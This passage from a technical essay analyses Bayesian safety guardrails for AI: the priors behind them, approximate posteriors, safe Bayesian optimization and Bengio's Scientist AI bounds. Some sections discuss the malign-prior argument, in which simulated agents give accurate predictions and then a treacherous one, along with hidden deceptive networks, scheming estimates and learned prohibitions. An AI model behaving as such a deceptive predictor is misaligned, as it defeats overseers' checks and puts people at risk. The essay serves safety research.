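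The obvious remedy is to include dangerous cases more often in training than the system will meet them in use. This need not harm its performance. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows, in a simplified model of a transformer, that training on exactly the mix of tasks that will come up later is not always best. However, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more variety in training improved performance on new tasks but reduced accuracy on the training tasks for one of the two types of learner.

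Some omitted dangers consist of familiar steps. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider a task that has zero weight in pretraining but breaks down into subtasks that do have weight. The network can't select the whole task, but it can carry out the subtasks one after another, and the final error is at most the accumulated error of the steps. Similarly, a guardrail might predict step by step that a valve sticks, pressure builds up and the flask bursts, even if its training data contain no such accident. But Tong and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the steps, and thinking of them may be the hardest part for a guardrail.

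### Widening a range that was too narrow

Sometimes the posterior shows that the prior has left something out. Suppose the prior for q, the chance that a sealed trial heats up, is uniform from 0 to 0.1, and 50 of 100 trials heat up. About 99 percent of the posterior then lies between 0.09 and 0.1. An engineer who sees this can extend the prior's range, which Bayes' rule can't do by itself.

*Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a way to automate this step for a robot arm that uses a soft silicone strip to knock the top cube off a stack. The robot practises in a simulator, which needs values for the strip's length and stiffness. The system starts with a range for each, compares simulations with one recorded real movement, and computes a posterior. After each round, a rule called EDGE checks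 how much of the posterior lies near the ends of each range. If the share at one end exceeds about half a percent, EDGE moves that end outward by 20 percent of the range, up to a physical limit. Because this threshold is low, the range keeps growing until almost none of the posterior lies near its ends.

The robot performed better with adapted ranges on three of four real strips. On the fourth, the original range was already suitable, and the robot did better with it. The experimenters ran each policy only four times on each strip, so this is modest evidence.

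They don't start with the widest range because extreme values make the simulator fail. In their tests with a predator-prey model, wider ranges also wasted more simulations and did not reliably lead to the true values. In the same model, wrong ranges for two parameters distorted the estimates of the other two, whose ranges were right.

Posterior mass at the edge of the starting range doesn't prove that the true value lies outside it. All four strips had real lengths within the range, but for two the posterior was concentrated at a limit on length. Kamaras and colleagues point out that the simulator settings that best reproduce an object's behaviour can differ from its real properties. This hardly matters for a robot in a simulator, where the aim is to match the behaviour, but it would matter for a guardrail that uses the fitted values to predict the outcome of an untried procedure.

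The method also requires a parameter with a bounded range. If the prior leaves out a chemical reaction altogether, no parameter describes it, and the posterior may lie in the middle of the wrong theory's parameter ranges, away from any edge.

### How an approximation drops a peak

A prior can include a danger that the approximate posterior leaves out. Suppose a mixture explodes if its temperature exceeds 140 degrees. The exact posterior p for its peak temperature puts 90 percent of its weight on a normal distribution centred on 60 degrees and 10 percent on one centred on 160, each with a standard deviation of 10. Under p, the probability of an explosion is about 9.8 percent.

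Now suppose the system can store only a single normal distribution q. It might choose q to minimise either of two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

D(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q/p) over samples from q

D(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p/q) over samples from p

| Distribution | D(q ‖ p) in nats | D(p ‖ q) in nats | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow q, centred on 60 | 0.1 | 4.7 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |
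| Broad q, centred on 70 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| Exact posterior | 0 | 0 | 9.8% |

D(q ‖ p) penalises q for putting weight where p has almost none, such as between the peaks. Ignoring the hotter peak adds only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1, to D(q ‖ p), because samples from the narrow q never reach that peak. D(p ‖ q) averages over samples from p, a tenth of which come from the hotter peak, so ignoring that peak makes D(p ‖ q) very large. Minimising D(q ‖ p) therefore gives the narrow distribution, and minimising D(p ‖ q) gives the broad one.

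The broad distribution covers both peaks but underestimates the risk by a factor of about seven, because it puts much of its weight between them. A guardrail with a 5 percent threshold would allow the procedure using either approximation. An approximation therefore has to cover a danger and give it about the right weight.

Standard variational inference, a common way to approximate posteriors, minimises D(q ‖ p) because this needs samples only from q. A system can instead target D(p ‖ q), as the robot experiment did, by drawing hypotheses from the prior, simulating data from each, and training a network to recover the hypothesis from the data. However, a danger with a prior weight of one in a million appears in only about one in a million simulations, so the network may never learn to recognise it.

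### Generative flow networks

For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues want a neural network to do this inference quickly for any question, instead of starting a new search each time. This is called amortised inference because it spreads the computation used in training over many later answers. One candidate is a generative flow network, which builds a hypothesis one choice at a time. It might, for example, write a theory symbol by symbol. Training should make Q(τ), the probability that the network produces a theory τ, equal to the posterior probability of τ.

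If each theory can be built in only one way, a common training loss for this is

loss(τ) = ( log Z + log Q(τ) − log[ P(τ) · P(D | τ) ] )²

The product in square brackets is the numerator of Bayes' rule, which the system can compute for any one theory. The network learns the number Z along with Q. If the loss is zero for every theory, then Q(τ) equals P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Z. Since the values of Q sum to 1, Z must equal P(D), and Q must be the exact posterior.

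A network that reached this optimum would cover every plausible hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that the Scientist AI's training objective has a single optimal solution, which training should approach as computing power increases. By contrast, they say, current AI systems tend to become more prone to misalignment and deception with more training.

The loss also has the practical advantage that developers can evaluate it during training on any theory, even one the network would not have produced. They can therefore feed in theories that describe known dangers and correct the network if it gives them too little weight.

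But training can correct only what it visits. If it never reaches the hotter peak in the temperature example, the network can make the loss zero everywhere training visits by rescaling the rest of the posterior to sum to 1 and setting Z to 90 percent of its correct value. The loss would then not reveal the omission. If training uses only theories that the network samples itself, the problem is the same as in variational inference. Malkin and colleagues showed in 2022 that, on average, such training adjusts Q in the direction that reduces D(q ‖ p).

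Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks in 2021 and reported that the networks found more diverse good solutions than competing methods, both on a test problem with many peaks and in designing molecules. These results are encouraging about finding many peaks, but a safety case must establish which peaks are missing, and in a real problem nobody has the full list.

The transformers in the in-context experiments also perform amortised inference. Their objective had a single optimum too, and they did not reach it when there were many tasks. According to Gibson and colleagues, a network trained on more chains than the second threshold can't reliably store and retrieve any of them, whereas an exact Bayesian would still have identified the right one. The failure was harmless in that experiment because the network estimated each chain from the data it was given, but a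 guardrail that lost its specific theories of danger might have no such fallback.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

Some laboratories already use a prior to determine which experiments a machine may run on itself. Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by trial and error while trying never to test an unsafe setting. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for this, in 2015, and a year later Berkenkamp and colleagues used a version of it to tune a quadrotor's flight controller.

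The prior is a Gaussian process, under which the machine's performance at any finite set of settings has a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the performance at two settings is correlated. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is a length scale chosen by the engineer. After some tests, the posterior gives each setting x an expected performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). In a simple version, the algorithm treats x as safe if

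μ(x) − β · σ(x) ≥ the safety limit

It starts from a setting the engineer knows to be safe and tests only settings that pass this check. Each result can add settings to the safe region.

Suppose the safety limit is 0, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an exact measurement at the starting setting gives 2. If β is 2, the algorithm approves every setting within 0.83ℓ of the start. If the engineer has chosen a length scale ten times too long, which one measurement can't reveal, this region extends more than eight true length scales from the start, and the measurement gives almost no information about performance that far away.

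The guarantee for a particular machine also requires a bound B on the norm of its performance function. The kernel determines this norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. If measurements are exact, setting β to B is enough, but noisy measurements require a larger β. Raising B from 2 to 4 in the example would shrink the approved distance from 0.83ℓ to 0.47ℓ.

This norm bound is an extra assumption about the machine that belief in the prior does not justify. With a kernel like this one, a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability one. The prior therefore gives zero probability to the set of functions that the guarantee covers, even though it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of each of them.

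In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues criticised how these guarantees are used, pointing out that practical implementations usually replace the β from the proof with a convenient constant, which invalidates the guarantee. They also saw the norm bound as a central obstacle because engineers have no good way to find it for an unknown function. One of their alternatives assumes only a limit on how steeply performance can change and a limit on the noise. In the example, if performance changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.5 of the start is safe. Engineers may find a maximum slope easier to judge than the norm bound, but it is still an assumption, and a sudden resonance in the machine could violate it.

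Another approach is to learn the prior from similar machines, as Rothfuss and colleagues did in 2022. To check calibration, they hid some of the earlier measurements, predicted them from the rest, and counted how often the true values fell within the predicted ranges. Among the kernel settings that passed, they looked for those that gave the narrowest ranges, so that the algorithm would be no more cautious than necessary. In tests on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors sped up tuning while maintaining safety.

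This check improves on choosing a length scale by hand, but it covers only the kinds of machine in the earlier data. Even if the new machine comes from the same population, zero failures in 20 earlier machines would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If none of the 20 had a loose bearing, the learned prior could pass the check and still be far too confident about a machine that has one.

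Tokmak and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating the norm from the data collected during tuning, and tested their method on a real inverted pendulum. A finite set of measurements cannot by itself bound the norm from above, because a function can have a narrow spike between two tested settings. Any estimate from data therefore has to assume that such spikes are unlikely.

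## When hypotheses or predictors are dangerous in themselves

A prior over all computer programs includes programs that simulate scheming agents, and a random initialisation could in principle produce a network that hides dangers from its users. A designer can't assign these zero probability without also excluding hypotheses and networks that the system needs. Safety therefore depends on their probability being small, and the arguments about how small it is are much less settled than the proofs of the harm bounds.

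### The argument that a simplicity prior is malign

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior (also called the Solomonoff prior), which favours short programs, would give much of its weight to programs whose simulated inhabitants deliberately shape its predictions. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Suppose the laboratory's system uses such a prior to predict its sensor readings. One program that predicts them simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the sensor. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write the readings where the program looks for its output. If the second program is about as short as the first, those inhabitants control much of the prediction. They could supply accurate readings for years, then a false one when the system assesses a procedure they want humans to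 run.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns treacherous need not be longer than one that is always correct, because it contains only the physics of a universe whose inhabitants work out the treacherous strategy themselves.

The argument depends on simple universes producing such inhabitants. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and guesses that the rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading the output would together take about 16 bytes. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with purposeful inhabitants. Nobody has shown that a pattern this small leads to intelligent life, but the argument requires only one suitable universe among all those that short programs can describe.

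It also matters that the prior doesn't penalize long running times, since life may take an extremely long time to evolve. The speed prior addresses this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The penalty is mild, since a run of 10⁶⁰ steps adds only about 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

### Whether anyone could exploit it

The inhabitants must also have a reason to influence the prior and the ability to do so. They might want resources in other universes, or somebody there to write a program that shares their goals. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a discussion of Christiano's essay, describes how they might choose their targets. They would sample civilisations at random and find the inputs to which those civilisations apply universal induction. They would then weight each input by how probable their own universe is under the prior that civilisation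 uses, and by how much they would gain from corrupting the output.

This would take a lot of computation. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts the whole argument. The discussion there centers on whether there is a gap between the power needed to use a universal prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. One participant replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency.

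The doubt seems more serious for a guardrail on real hardware, because each hypothesis can use only part of the guardrail's computing power. Within that share, the inhabitants of a hypothesis would have to evolve, discover that the guardrail exists and work out what it will be asked. In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy answers that a powerful reasoner could estimate what such civilisations would do without simulating them in detail, and that a defence based on the system being too weak to do this would fail as systems improve.

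Two other objections are less convincing. The first is that a universe's inhabitants may not control its simplest output channels, because the simplest way to read a universe is to start at time zero, before they exist. But the honest program has the same difficulty, since it has to find one sensor in an entire universe. The second is that civilisations with different goals might cancel each other out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple universe may dominate any particular decision.

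### Whether malign programs would have enough weight

The inhabitants gain influence only if their program has about as much weight as the honest programs. For this, the argument relies on what its proponents call the anthropic update. Universal induction doesn't take into account that somebody is feeding it data to help them make a decision. The inhabitants do, so they can ignore all the worlds in which nobody relies on such a prior.

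Xu guesses that they would care about only one decision in a thousand, and about only one universe in a million to a billion, because the other universes use versions of the prior that give them little weight. Together these factors make their program 10⁹ to 10¹² times as competitive, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. But the estimate of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the universe itself spans nearly 8,000 bits, so a 40-bit advantage is too small to settle the comparison. A program might also make the anthropic update directly, without any inhabitants, and nobody knows which version would be shorter.

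The choice of programming language adds to the uncertainty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the familiar problems that the prior depends on this choice and that no computer can calculate it. The usual replies are that the different versions converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Xu suggests using the dependence on language as a defence, by choosing the language using historical data that outsiders would need a lot of computation to simulate, so that they wouldn't know which version of the prior to target.

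Universal induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, considers this a mistake that lends the argument some credence, but still has many reservations. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests fixing the mistake with a form of induction that makes the anthropic update itself, but warns that other civilisations could then run many such inductors on plausible copies of our data, giving the system reason to think it was one of theirs.

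The damage a malign program can do is also limited, because a mixture predicts nearly as well as any program it contains. If a malign program starts out 2³⁰ times as probable as the honest one, it loses this lead after assigning a probability of 1/2 to each of thirty readings that the honest program predicted with certainty. A commenter on Wyeth's essay defends the prior partly on these grounds and adds that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply. For a safety case, however, the same thirty bits also allow one false prediction that gives an explosion a probability of one in a billion.

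So the argument is a reason not to assume that malign programs have negligible weight in a universal prior, but it is not a good reason to think that they dominate it. A designer also can't escape the argument just by avoiding universal priors. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, maintains that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument and that a more general argument can replace it.

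### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to recognise a malign hypothesis. Their agent imitates a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to choose the next action. It has a countable set of models of the demonstrator, each with positive prior weight, and assumes one of them is correct. It uses a cutoff α to select the leading models, by the same share rule that defines the cautious set.

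For each possible action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. The agent takes each action with that lowest probability. With the remaining probability, it asks for help.

Suppose a technician is deciding whether to open a valve. The correct model gives opening it a probability of 0.01 and leaving it shut 0.99. A malign model that agreed with the correct one on every earlier decision now gives opening it 0.8 and leaving it shut 0.2. The agent uses the lowest probability for each action, so it opens the valve with probability 0.01, leaves it shut with probability 0.2, and asks the technician with the remaining probability of 0.79. As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, the agent itself is never more likely to open the valve than the technician is.

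The disagreement also lowers the malign model's weight. Each time the technician answers by leaving the valve shut, the odds of the correct model against the malign one rise by a factor of 0.99/0.2, or about five. If the malign model started out a thousand times as probable, ten such answers would remove it from a set with an α of 0.0005. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, has a finite expected value, so the agent asks less and less often. They also bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been in charge throughout.

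I think this is the most convincing answer to malign hypotheses, but it works only if their weight is not overwhelming. If one malign model is 10⁹ times as probable as the correct one, α has to be below about 10⁻⁹ for the correct model to qualify. The bound on questions grows with 1/α³, so it would be far too large to be reassuring. With such a low cutoff, the set could also contain many malign models, each of which could force a question at a different time.

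A guardrail based on the cautious set gets only part of this protection. A malign hypothesis can't lower the harm bound by predicting that a dangerous action is safe, but it can raise the bound by predicting harm. If the agent proposes ten procedures, one hypothesis in the set can determine which is carried out by predicting disaster for the other nine, which the guardrail then blocks. The imitating agent asks the demonstrator when its models disagree, and the answer counts against the malign model. Blocking a procedure provides no such evidence, because nobody finds out what would have happened.

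### Whether a malicious agent's hypothesis predicts its own harm

Bengio and colleagues reply differently in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI Predictor, arguing that the exact posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being such an agent, because it has no goals concerning its own outputs. If a hypothesis with a malicious agent came to dominate, they say, developers could detect it by asking the system for its explanations of the data. The dominant hypothesis would also make the system more cautious, since a posterior that models a malicious agent gives high probability to the harm that agent would do.

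This works well for an agent inside the world that the hypothesis describes. If the laboratory's data suggest that an employee is sabotaging the equipment, the hypothesis that fits the data will also predict more sabotage, and the guardrail will block procedures that give the employee a chance to do more damage.

It works less well for Christiano's case, in which an agent outside the simulated laboratory produces the hypothesis's predictions, including those about harm. The agent can choose any probability for an explosion, so the hypothesis can give a harm estimate of 0.001 for a procedure that will in fact explode. The explosion would refute the hypothesis, but only after the harm had occurred.

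Asking for explanations might still reveal the agent. The proposed system's Explainer component suggests natural-language statements that may account for the data, and one of these could be about outside simulators. But a program like the one in the Game of Life example consists of a few rules and a starting pattern, and contains no statement about anyone's intentions. Someone would have to run it, or reason about it at length, to learn that it produces schemers.

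Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining danger, a malicious process hidden in the network's weights, as a difference between the network and the exact posterior. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem. Their theorem about dangerous Predictors concerns that difference and leaves open whether the exact posterior is itself malign.

### What it means for a prior to be neutral

In the 2026 paper, the broad prior over causal models is meant to be epistemically neutral. The weight it gives a model should not depend on what would happen if someone deployed the resulting system.

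Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry. They consider every way of shuffling possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question before and after any such shuffle. Let σx and σy be the shuffled versions of x and y. The posterior, Pₙ, passes this test because shuffling doesn't change the data D:

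Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x)

One of their examples is a position on a number line that moves left or right at random, with odds that partly depend on the released predictions. A self-fulfilling Predictor could try to steer the position towards +5 from either side. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. But it may steer towards 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image.

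An explosion has few natural symmetric counterparts. A shuffle can exchange it only with an event that is equally probable given the same past, and the symmetry restricts the Predictor only if the Predictor's question language can describe both events. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

The proof that the posterior is neutral works for every prior, including one dominated by malign hypotheses, because the shuffles are defined to preserve whatever prior the designer chose. The symmetry therefore shows only that Bayes' rule adds no preference about the future to any already in the prior. Christiano's argument also starts from a preference for short descriptions, so a prior chosen on neutral grounds can still give weight to agents that are not neutral.

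The paper applies the same idea to training. The training process must not reward, rank or select a network based on the effects its answers would have after deployment, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. Observed consequences may enter a later dataset, but only as ordinary records for a new training run. This restriction removes an obvious reason for a network to become manipulative, but it is not sufficient. Pretraining a language model on a fixed collection of texts also rewards only prediction, and Bengio and colleagues think such models may still learn to imitate human drives. To prevent this, they also convert most texts into records that somebody made a claim, so the Predictor has to explain the claim instead of imitating it.

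### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if the exact posterior is safe, a trained network Q only approximates it. For a chosen harmful event H, Bengio and colleagues define the residual risk of Q as

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | release Q's answers behind the guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer)

or zero if this is negative. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand, for example, adds about 6.9. A Predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds a limit that the designer sets.

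The training loss is zero only for a network that matches the posterior exactly. The proof divides networks into bands of similar loss. ν₀ is the distribution of networks at random initialisation, and νₜ is their distribution after t steps of training, over all possible runs. Two quantities determine the bound.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band at initialisation. C_bad is a number such that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by more than C_bad. In symbols, for every band B and step t,

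νₜ(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad · ν₀(dangerous | B)

Theorem 5.26 states that the probability of having a dangerous network at any given step is at most C_bad · R_shell. To prove it, we add up the dangerous networks band by band:

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B) ≤ Σ C_bad · R_shell · νₜ(B) = C_bad · R_shell

The inequality uses the two definitions, and the last step holds because the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. The proof also assumes that training can't produce networks that had zero probability at initialisation.

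| Largest dangerous fraction at initialisation | C_bad | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1,000 | One in a million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1, so no guarantee |
| 0.01 in a high-loss band that training leaves unchanged, one in a million in a low-loss band that training enriches 1,000 times | 1,000 | 10, so no guarantee |

In the last row, the true probability never exceeds 0.01. The theorem does not establish this because it multiplies the worst fraction by the worst enrichment, even though the two come from different bands. A sharper version in the paper's appendix treats each band separately.

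The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. With finitely many bands, this is always true, since we can set C_bad to the reciprocal of the smallest positive dangerous fraction. But the bound is then at least 1. Whether the theorem is reassuring therefore depends entirely on the sizes of the two numbers, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare at initialisation?

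Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns in the conversations of each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of networks that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

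But that number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. A network applies the same weights to every conversation, so one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. For instance, the network might rate any gradual change in a user's mood as harmless. If one network in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least about one in a million.

The appendix supports the argument geometrically, representing a network's errors as an arrow with one component for each effective dimension of a loss band. In the simplest case, every direction is equally likely, and a network is dangerous only if its harm-related components together hold an unusually large share of the arrow's squared length. With a million dimensions, 100 of them harm-related, their average combined share is 0.0001. If danger requires a share of 0.01, the formula puts the fraction of networks that are dangerous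 below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. If a share of 0.0002 is enough, the bound rises to about four in a billion.

Errors that vary together reduce the number of independent dimensions. Suppose only 10,000 directions are independent and 100 of them are still harm-related. The average share is then 0.01, and roughly half of all networks in the band reach the dangerous level. The paper acknowledges that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with common directions of variation. An experimenter would therefore mainly need to measure how errors are correlated.

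The theorem concerns the rare randomly initialised networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one, and these may have abilities that make coordinated deception possible. A typical random network is the wrong comparison, since it can't do anything, let alone carry out a complex plan. A low average loss doesn't rule out danger, because a network can still be badly wrong about a rare case, as Theory A was about overheated mixtures. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which helps only if the sampled questions resemble those that matter.

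Because the bound assumes random initialisation, the paper also rules out starting from an existing language model. Such a model may already have absorbed human goals, so the fraction of dangerous networks could be much higher. Developers would have to give up one of the cheapest ways to build a capable Predictor, although the paper accepts that experiments on fine-tuned language models could provide some evidence.

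### Counting arguments and simplicity

The argument for a small R_shell reverses an older argument that dangerous networks are common. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined whether an AI might behave well during training so that it could gain power later. Many goals would give it a reason to do this, while comparatively few would make it behave well for the intended reason. He put some weight on a loose version of this counting argument and estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that understand their own situation.

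Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Evan Hubinger replied that one should count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves, and that simple functions have many more of these.

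This exchange applies to the chatbot example too. Multiplying 10,000 probabilities counts patterns of answers and treats the answers as unrelated. If networks tend to implement simple functions, a short rule that produces all the errors will be much more common than the product implies. A rule that takes 50 bits to describe might occur in one network in 10¹⁵, which would still be excellent for safety, but a ten-bit rule might occur in one in a thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for any real harm.

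Experiments give fairly good evidence that networks favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) gave random weights to small networks with seven binary inputs. Such a network can represent up to 2¹²⁸ functions, and simple ones came up many orders of magnitude more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues found that this bias can be strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. But Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that the bias isn't universal and depends on the architecture, including the activation function.

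Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that, on several small classification tasks, ordinary training found particular functions about as often as random sampling of networks that fit the training data would. This suggests that the training method added little bias of its own, as a small C_bad requires. Peleg and Hein (2024) found more mixed results with few training examples, where the benefit of wider networks came from the training method but the effect of extra depth came from the architecture. None of these experiments involved networks capable of strategic deception, so they are weak evidence about how often training would favour it.

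Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by searching for dangerous networks within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove much less. Even with unbiased sampling, it would take about three billion networks from the band to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one in a billion is dangerous, and a randomly initialised network would almost never predict well.

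### When the exact posterior is not safe enough

According to the paper, the trained network should approach the exact posterior as computing power grows. If the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the network becomes safe in the limit, without any assumption about C_bad. The theorem adds protection against dangerous networks that might appear earlier in training.

Both results require the posterior's own residual risk to be within the designer's limit. The guardrail doesn't ensure this because it checks one answer at a time, and small risks can add up, as they did in the bandit experiment. If the posterior is unsafe in this way, most networks that match it closely will be unsafe too, so R_shell will be close to 1 in the lowest loss bands. Bengio and colleagues list keeping the posterior's residual risk within the limit as a separate condition that developers must check for each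 harm and each way of deploying the system.

A posterior that underestimates a danger is harder to notice. The definition of residual risk rounds probabilities below a small floor up to that floor. If the prior gives a danger so little weight that its estimated probability stays below the floor whether or not the system answers, every network has zero residual risk. No network then counts as dangerous, so R_shell and the bound are both zero even though the danger is real.

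## Zero probability used as a prohibition

Designers sometimes want to use zero probability to prohibit an action. For example, perhaps an AI assistant should never send a confidential document to an outsider, however urgent the request sounds, and the designer may want that rule to survive any later training. Assigning zero probability to the action, or to the possibility that it is acceptable, would achieve this because no experience could raise that probability.

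*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares such prohibitions with rules that an agent learns from what humans reward. In each round of its model, many copies of an assistant receive the same request, and each either shares or withholds a document. Humans then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies for the next round, and the others produce none.

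Suppose humans reward sharing in 80 percent of rounds. A single copy does best by always sharing, but if every copy does so, the first round that rewards withholding wipes them all out. If a fraction f of the copies share, the population's long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 · log f + 0.2 · log(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when f is 0.8, which matches the frequency of rewards, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68 percent of the time.

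The assistant doesn't know this frequency in advance. It starts with a Beta prior, which works like a record of imaginary earlier rounds, α of which rewarded sharing and β of which rewarded withholding. After n real rounds, k of which rewarded sharing, the assistant shares with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

In this model, an agent's probability of taking an action equals the probability it assigns to that action being acceptable. For example, its probability of sharing is also its estimate of how often humans reward sharing.

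### Stronger priors and the prohibition at their limit

Suppose humans never reward sharing. With a uniform prior (α = β = 1), the assistant shares with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on. Over 139 rounds, the average number of times each situation comes up in the paper's main simulation, this adds up to 4.52 expected violations. Raising β to 10,000 reduces the total to 0.014. But for any finite β, the expected number of violations grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

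The designer can instead put a probability q on the exact hypothesis that humans never reward sharing, and spread the rest uniformly over the possible frequencies. Each round that rewards withholding makes this hypothesis more probable. If q is 0.99, the expected number of violations stays below −ln 0.99, or about 0.010, however long the assistant runs. Both kinds of prior become prohibitions when β is infinite or q is 1.

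| Prior | Expected violations in 139 rounds | Chance that 100 copies never violate in 139 rounds | Task-only rewards needed to reverse the rule | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 rounds if humans reward sharing 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.52 | Below 0.0001 | 100 | 0.92 |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | Below 0.0001 | 199 | 0.31 |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 10,099 | 0.001 |
| q = 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.37 | 100 | 0.04 |
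| Prohibition | 0 | 1 | Never | 0.001 |

The expected number of violations is for one copy, checked once per round. If a single violation would end the whole deployment, for instance because a regulator would shut it down, what matters is the chance that no copy ever commits one. With 100 copies, that chance is only one in four, even with a prior equivalent to 10,000 imaginary rounds.

The rule may also have to survive later training that rewards only finishing the task. The table shows how many of these rewards it takes, after 100 rounds of rewarded withholding, before at least half the copies share. The first violation comes much sooner, and under the uniform prior it is more likely than not to occur within 12 rounds.

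The prior with q = 0.99 offers no more protection here than the uniform one. If humans never reward sharing, a reward for sharing has probability zero, so a single such reward permanently rules out the hypothesis, even if a faulty scorer gave it. A designer could allow for errors by replacing "never" with "one time in a thousand". By my calculation, after 100 rounds of withholding, that hypothesis would still be more likely than not after three rewards for sharing, but not after a fourth. But the assistant would then share about one time in a thousand instead of never.

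### When the prohibition is a mistake

If humans reward sharing 5 percent of the time, a population prohibited from sharing dies out the first time sharing is rewarded, which takes 20 rounds on average. With 100 copies, the chance of surviving 139 rounds is about 0.001 under the prohibition. It is 0.92 under the uniform prior, because some copies are usually sharing when the reward comes.

A learner with a prior of q = 0.99 can discover that the prior was wrong, but usually too late. After 20 rounds of withholding, each copy shares with a probability of about 0.00002, so the chance that any of the 100 copies shares is about 0.2 percent. Brennan and colleagues prove that both kinds of learner survive in an infinitely large population, where even a tiny fraction leaves some copies alive, but with 100 copies a strong prior can be nearly as fatal as a prohibition.

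This result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing selection rule. Suppose a copy that wrongly withholds the document keeps a tenth of its offspring, while a copy that wrongly shares it still keeps none. A policy of never sharing then grows fastest whenever humans reward sharing at most 10 percent of the time, so at 5 percent the prohibition is the best policy, although it was fatal under the original rule.

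The case for matching the frequency of rewards also depends on all copies facing the same judgment. If each copy serves a different user who judges it independently, the population grows fastest when every copy takes the action that users reward more often, which at 5 percent again means never sharing.

I think most deployments are closer to these variants, because an operator rarely deletes every copy of an assistant for refusing one legitimate request. The original rule probably exaggerates the consequences of a mistaken prohibition, though it may be right that one violation can end a deployment.

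The variants also separate what the assistant believes from what it does. A learner with the 10 percent threshold can withhold the document every time while its estimate is below the threshold, and start sharing if the estimate rises above it. After 100 rounds of withholding, it would take more than ten task-only rewards to make it share. If a copy that wrongly withholds loses only half its offspring, it would take more than 100. Until then, the assistant's probability of sharing is exactly zero, but it still keeps track of whether the rule is right.

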